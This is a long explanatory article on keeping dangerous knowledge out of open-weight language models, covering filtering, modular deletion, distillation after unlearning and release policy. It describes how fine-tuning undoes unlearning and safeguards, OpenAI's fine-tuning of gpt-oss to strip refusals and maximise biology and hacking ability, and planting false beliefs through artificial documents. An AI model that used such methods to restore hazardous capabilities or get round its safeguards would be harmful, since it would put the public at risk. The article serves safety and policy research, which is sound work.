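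The researchers also measured how much of the knowledge ends up outside the reserved weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed, and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of it, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same documents would have let the model learn from all of them. The share of knowledge left outside the reserved weights also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

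In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep it from learning biology. They compared their method with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, and more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. It needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general quality.

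The model with reserved weights was no harder to retrain than the strictly filtered one. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text in both cases, compared with 85 million after the simpler filter and 13 million after unlearning with RMU. Any advantage of reserved weights over strict filtering must therefore come from how they handle imperfect labels and how much other knowledge the model keeps.

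### One training run, several models

Because the deletion comes last, the developer can keep a copy of the model from before that step. This copy could serve as the unfiltered model that Rathi and Radford propose giving to trusted users, so the developer would not need a second pretraining run.

Roland and colleagues designed their method around this possibility. They added a small module for each sensitive subject alongside the main network in every layer. If h is what enters the layer, then its output is

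E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where E₀ is the main network, E₁, E₂ and so on are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment on real text, virology papers always trained the virology module but trained the main network only half the time. General text trained the main network, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the main network would work with or without it.

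One training run with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, can provide 16 combinations of subjects. Roland and colleagues mainly compared five of these, using the main network alone and then with one module at a time. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much computation. At every size they tested, the modular model's abilities closely matched those of a filtered model.

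When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the modular model did clearly better than the filtered one at excluding the unwanted knowledge. The filtered model could predict text on the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% as much computation, compared with 60% for the modular model. The modular model therefore still contained a good deal of knowledge about all of those subjects.

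A developer could publish the main network and keep the modules on its own servers for approved users. It would have to guard the modules closely, because they fit the published network and a leaked one could presumably restore the missing subject without any fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation, and they warn that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap too much.

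*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to larger models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. It trained add-on modules for a finished model, so its results provide little evidence about knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

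*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method meant to separate dangerous knowledge after pretraining. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX finds the experts that the router chooses more often for dangerous text than for general text, and adds copies of them to the model.

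In further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the original ones, with the new experts switched off. The original experts gradually lose some of their knowledge of the dangerous subject because they are no longer trained on it, and the router learns to send dangerous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts. Some of the knowledge remains in the rest of the model, so the developer applies a light round of RMU to it.

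Jin and colleagues tested this on models with up to 35 billion parameters, far larger than those in the pretraining experiments. The largest originally scored 83.2% on the WMDP biology exam. RMU alone reduced the score to 44.1%, and REX reduced it to 32.4%. Ordinary further training on 250 million tokens raised the RMU version's score to 78.3%, but the REX version's to only 42.8%.

This comparison seems to test the developer's own post-training, not an attack. Jin and colleagues have the developer reattach the new experts during post-training, so that they absorb any dangerous material, and delete them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts and has no reason to keep the dangerous material separate. The need for RMU is another reason for caution, because fine-tuning easily reverses RMU.

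### Copying an unlearned model

Another way to treat a finished model is distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that it can also keep unwanted knowledge in the teacher from passing to the student.

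Lee and colleagues started with a teacher model that had never seen the forget domain, which was Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. They trained two students to match its outputs almost exactly, one that had already learned the forget domain and one that started from random weights. The two students behaved almost identically until the researchers fine-tuned them on the forget domain. The student with prior knowledge then relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the teacher.

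A developer with a finished model has no such teacher, but can make an approximate one with ordinary unlearning. The unlearned model still contains the knowledge, but its outputs reveal little of it, so a student trained from random weights on those outputs learns little of it. In some of the tests, these students resisted fine-tuning nearly as well as models trained on filtered data.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. The damaged weights are

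θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights, β sets how strong the noise is, and α sets how much of the original to replace, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Distillation from the undamaged version then restores the useful abilities. Greater damage makes the forget domain harder to restore but takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

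The saving applies only if the original model already exists. A developer starting from nothing would have to train the first model too, bringing the total to 1.6 to 1.8 training runs, whereas filtering needs one. The method makes more sense for a company that finds a problem too late to filter, or that was going to distil its model anyway.

The evidence is also weaker for realistic knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the method slowed the recovery of proxy knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, by an average of 4.88%, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

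### Circuit breaking and false biology

One of two additions EleutherAI tried with its filtered models was circuit breaking, which limits the model's use of text supplied in a prompt. The combination also resisted attacks on the model's internal activity better than filtering alone, but it was at best slightly better against fine-tuning, which soon undoes circuit breaking.

The other addition was the false biology papers that often raised exam scores. EleutherAI had reason to expect better results, because Anthropic had earlier used artificial documents to implant false beliefs in models. The papers seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but EleutherAI found no convincing benefit overall. It suggests that the falsehoods may have been too disconnected, because Claude rewrote each paper separately and the errors didn't form a consistent false account for a model to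 learn.

Glarou and Jaggi's suppression avoids this problem because it doesn't teach the model anything in place of the removed text. They compared it with six other training objectives, several of which pushed the model towards a particular alternative, such as the predictions of a weaker model. Making the removed text less probable gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. But none of the alternatives involved false facts, so a more coherent set of false documents might still work.

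### How the methods compare

| Method | Largest model | Resistance to fine-tuning | Training cost | Harm to useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression during pretraining (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion parameters | 20 times that of filtering, measured on medical papers | About 2% more computation | Slight in general, more in biology |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | About the same as filtering | 5–6% more computation | Slight |
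| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | About the same as filtering in a short test | One training run for all versions | Slight |
| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | 35 billion | Kept most of its effect in the developer's own post-training | Further training of a finished model | Less than 3 points on MMLU |
| Distillation after unlearning (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | Up to that of filtering in small models | 60–80% of retraining, at full strength | 4.88% on MMLU in the largest model |
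| Filtering with circuit breaking (EleutherAI) | 6.9 billion | At best slightly more than filtering alone | An extra post-training stage | Little on general exams |

The token counts behind these results are not comparable between studies. After plain filtering, recovery took 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model and at least 85 million in Shilov and colleagues' much smaller one. This is probably partly because each filtered model had to match an unfiltered one, and Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model set a higher standard. It had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, about 137 million tokens in all, and was tested on more articles of the same kind. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on web pages.

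It is safer to compare each method with filtering in the same study, and in those comparisons only suppression has produced a large gain. Suppression is also the newest of the pretraining methods, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting. Casper and colleagues note that no benchmark has yet thoroughly compared ways of making models resist tampering. They think such methods might work better if applied during pretraining rather than later, which fits the suppression results. Glarou and Jaggi list a direct comparison with reserved weights as future work.

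## What does this mean for deciding whether to release a model's weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its usual way of correcting mistakes. It can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that this only helps if people choose to install it. Someone exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old copy.

Mistakes in data filtering become permanent once a model's weights are released. Suppose a developer learns after release that its filter missed a whole branch of virology. The developer can filter the corpus again and train a new model, but the old model stays in circulation with that knowledge in it. A company with a closed model can replace it, and block questions about that branch until the replacement is ready.

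To learn how people use the model after release, the developer has to rely on indirect signs, such as modified copies on public sites or misuse of similar hosted models. Researchers are working on hidden marks that would link a modified copy to its source, but Tse and colleagues say people can defeat these with some effort.

The developer therefore has to judge before release what other people could turn the model into. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone at once, from people who can only run a finished program to groups with about as much money and expertise as the developer. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability a company could safely offer through its own servers may be too dangerous to publish.

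### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models had often estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates measure the model as released, which a determined attacker would change. Testing only the released version may also become more misleading as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models show a wider gap between their dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards.

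Wallace and colleagues tried to build the version of gpt-oss that an attacker would want. They imagined a group with machine learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The group could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's best internal methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

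They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the strengthened gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too.

The strengthened model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with a web browser. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, but on most tests another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss.

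The extra training made little difference to the models' hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. These results are a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026, since Kimi K3.1 Pro solves four-fifths of the tasks on its developer's hacking test.

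Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available to attackers but wouldn't significantly advance them. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025 and says these results contributed to the decision.

### What the test left out

The test did not measure how well OpenAI's data filter would withstand an attack. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the documents they had filtered out might have improved it further, but they didn't try this. The attacker they imagined could easily have afforded it. A million dollars would pay for about 20,000 runs of EleutherAI's $50 attack, though gpt-oss is larger and would cost more to train.

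OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is a reasonable way to err when estimating how much risk a release adds. It doesn't help establish how dangerous the strengthened model was in absolute terms. That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement of o3. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, o3 was close to the "High" level and had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests.

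METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight, apparently because it considers OpenAI's answer about risk thresholds incomplete. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological and chemical capability in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see many of the model's scores but can't tell what results would have stopped the release.

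The review was narrow in other ways. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. The review also left out attackers and companies with more resources than the imagined group. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. Such a company could undo a data filter for everyone without meaning any harm.

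The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's release without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have tested more than they published, but outsiders could not tell.

At least one later release included a similar test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on weapons and hacking tasks. The company found them no more capable than existing open-weight models. It calls this a test of worst-case capabilities, but removing refusals is only the first part of what OpenAI did. Inkling might have done better after further training in biology or hacking.

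### Small steps add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied largely on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Comparing a model with those already available is reasonable up to a point. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another does little to stop them and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little after publishing weights.

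But the same argument can make data filtering look pointless. Suppose nine companies filter weapons biology out of their training data and a tenth publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data. Attackers can use the tenth model, while scientists who use the other nine still lose some useful knowledge. Each of the nine companies could then reasonably question whether to keep filtering.

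Filtering is therefore most valuable for a model that is more capable than every unfiltered model available for download, and loses much of that value when an unfiltered model catches up. This may not take long. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

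Even so, the nine companies have a reason to keep filtering every new model. Unless the tenth company keeps up with them, its model will eventually become outdated, and attackers will have to choose between an old model that has knowledge of the subject and a new one that plans and reasons better.

Another problem is that the baseline rises each time a more dangerous model is released. Suppose every developer agrees to publish only models that are at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After 15 releases that each use the full allowance, the most dangerous model is more than twice as dangerous as the original baseline (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though everyone has followed the rule. Tse and colleagues attribute a similar warning about accumulating risk to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Wallace and colleagues say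 that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small increases doesn't lead to a dangerous level.

DeepSeek combined the two approaches in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describe three tiers.

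| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Comparison with "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes), measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

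The baseline for L1, the lowest tier, rises whenever any company publishes a more capable model, even if that company was careless. DeepSeek can then treat more of its own models as L1. The red lines set a fixed limit for the higher tiers, but ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

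DeepSeek also tests every model it plans to publish without the filters that run on its servers. These tests match how people will use a downloaded copy, but the model can still refuse requests. Unless DeepSeek fine-tunes the model too, it will underestimate what an attacker could do, and it won't learn how quickly someone could restore knowledge that a data filter had kept out.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

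Tse and colleagues recommend data filtering as one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models. They also warn against relying on it alone and consider it necessary to test a model under adversarial fine-tuning before release. They say a developer should publish the weights without restrictions only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone modified the model. If the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, they recommend a restricted or gradual release. If the model crosses a red line, they recommend suspending the release.

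Under this scheme, a filter counts only to the extent that it withstands fine-tuning, so a developer can't place a model in the safest category just because it does badly on a biology test at release. The framework is voluntary. Z.AI, one of the organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models itself, so it has a commercial interest in keeping such releases possible but also practical experience of deciding about them.

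The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes a broader strategy called defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that no single failure is disastrous. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of the deployment and monitoring safeguards, so more depends on what it does in training. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 report says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk. They also cite it for two ways to find flaws before a model becomes widely available: giving auditors full access and releasing the model to progressively larger groups.

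The European Union has gone further in making such advice official. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP says the code lists filtering and cleaning training data, changing a model's behaviour and giving access in stages as examples of measures that may be appropriate. A company that signs the code can therefore choose other measures if it can justify them. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market.

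The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training one of EleutherAI's filtered models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a four-hundredth of that threshold, if we estimate six operations per parameter per training token. So the best evidence about filtering language models comes from models far too small for the chapter to cover.

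The EU's rules for systemic-risk models also apply to open-weight developers. Tse and colleagues say these developers have to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Someone who modifies a published model can also become legally responsible for the modified version if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or risk. This rule could apply to the biology start-up in METR's example, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker.

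The United States has taken a lighter approach. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. It also ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Such a process measures what a model can do, regardless of its training data. Data filtering has also achieved least against hacking, so the order gives developers little reason to filter dangerous biology material out of their training data.

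In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared safety rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues support these recommendations, but note that when someone modifies a model and uploads it again, the new copy doesn't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

The rules for publishing weights still differ widely between countries and companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that governance is falling behind AI's capabilities, and that people often treat openness as a goal in itself even when it is unclear how to release a model safely. It proposes a tiered approach instead of a choice between open and closed.

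### Can outsiders check that a developer filtered its data?

Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders usually have to take a claim of filtering on trust, but people who have the weights can check part of it. They can test the model on the missing subject, but a low score doesn't prove filtering. The model may be weak in general, or the developer may have used unlearning to hide the knowledge. Fine-tuning can help distinguish these cases. If training the model on some of the missing facts also brings back unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger found with unlearning, then the model had learned the subject.

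Passing this test may show little about how good the filter is. Measuring that requires comparing the model with one trained the same way on unfiltered data, as in the protein study, and a developer is unlikely to train a second copy of its largest model just for this. It could instead train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and let outsiders attack both, though the results might not hold for the full-sized model.

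An auditor could learn more from inside the company. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models, because testing only a model's replies can't show what someone could do by modifying it. To check a filter, auditors would also need access to the training data, or at least to the filter. With access to the filter alone, they could run their own labelled documents through it and count how many dangerous ones it missed, without the company having to reveal its training data. They would still have to confirm that the company used the same filter on that data.

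METR's review of gpt-oss shows the value and limits of confidential access. METR saw unpublished details of OpenAI's training data for the attack and persuaded the company to improve its tests. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions. A government could set stronger terms for auditors than a company would offer voluntarily.

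If a developer published its full filtered corpus, attackers could find the removed documents by comparing it with the public collection it came from. The developer could more safely publish its definition of dangerous material, the amount it removed from each kind of source and the filter's error rates. DeepSeek says its future model cards will include the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing the weights, and they could include this information too.

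Evidence about the finished model may be more useful for a release decision than proof that the filter worked as described. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* treats it as an open question how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. If outsiders could measure this reliably, a company would get credit for a filter only if it made the model hard to retrain.

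### Who decides what is dangerous?

Data filtering lets a developer decide what a model doesn't learn in training. EleutherAI used an existing benchmark to define dangerous biology, but someone had to decide what that benchmark would count as dangerous. Casper and colleagues point out that harmfulness depends on context, very little of which is available to a filter.

The software that filters dangerous material out of training data could also remove accounts of a massacre or criticism of a government. Critics who call data filtering censorship are right that these uses are technically the same. A user can tell that a model is restricted when it refuses to answer, but not when the material was filtered out of its training data.

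Filtering is hard to undo, which makes it more effective for censorship as well as for safety. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. If DeepSeek had filtered every mention of those subjects out of the pretraining data, Perplexity would have had to teach the model about them too.

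This is a good reason to limit filtering to a narrow set of serious hazards and to involve people outside the company in choosing them. If developers published how they define these hazards, people could at least object. The same concern is a weaker reason to reject filtering altogether, because every developer already selects its training text and discards a lot of text as spam or poor writing. Leaving weapons biology out of a model also doesn't remove it from libraries or scientific journals, and a scientist can still give the model a paper to read.

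Thinking Machines says that one benefit of open weights is that people can inspect and revise the choices a developer made in training. Data filtering partly conflicts with this. Others can still fine-tune a filtered model, but the more effective the filter is, the harder it is to reverse the developer's decision to filter.

### What researchers and defenders lose

Open weights help people who protect others from AI. Defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which matters when they can't send sensitive data to an outside company. Thinking Machines cites a US government competition in which the winning team fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI has also turned gpt-oss into a set of models that check whether text complies with a safety policy.

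A filter could weaken some of these uses. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses may be worse at recognising text about them, just as models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. It may therefore be a poor choice for screening questions to another model or filtering the next model's training data. Giving it a written policy or examples could help, but probably less than knowledge of the subject would.

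Safety researchers need open weights too. Much of what they know about how easily a model can be made to stop refusing harmful requests comes from experiments on published models. Most of these experiments don't require weapons knowledge, so filtering would interfere with them far less than keeping the weights private would. A biosecurity group that wants to estimate how much an unfiltered model could help an attacker has a stronger case than other researchers for access to one.

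A filtered open-weight model is less useful to virologists and some defenders than an unfiltered one, but it still gives most people more freedom than a model that stays on a company's servers. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper, who worked on EleutherAI's experiment, presents filtering as a way to "balance safety and innovation".

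### Fuller versions for vetted users

If open-weight models lack dangerous knowledge and closed models keep it, a few companies control who can use that knowledge. They may quickly approve a well-known laboratory but turn away a small university in a country where they have no staff. They could later withdraw access or raise the price. Thinking Machines worries more generally that without strong open models, expertise in training and using AI will be concentrated in a few labs. Tse and colleagues value open weights for spreading the benefits of AI, and influence over its development, beyond a few rich countries and firms.

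A narrow filter limits this problem, since most users don't need the missing knowledge. For those who do, a company could offer a fuller version, as Rathi and Radford suggest, or connect the filtered model to a restricted library. A public health agency or an international body could approve users and run the fuller version instead of the company, but it would need to protect the weights. If somebody stole and published them, filtering the public version would be of little use.

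Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let approved security partners test its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions. It then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage in which customers can fine-tune a model that remains on the company's servers. This allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the company can watch for it and close accounts.

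Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to prepare. This is especially useful against hacking, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. It is less useful against biological weapons if the necessary defences take years to build. The early stages may also make a model look safer than it is, since a patient attacker has good reason to behave well, or wait, until the weights are public.

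Thinking Machines says a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports at each stage, rather than treat the stages as a fixed path to publishing the weights. A model that is too risky to publish now may become safe to publish once defences improve. The company has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready. The developer can delay or stop at any stage before it publishes the weights, and data filtering is one of the few protections that remain afterwards.
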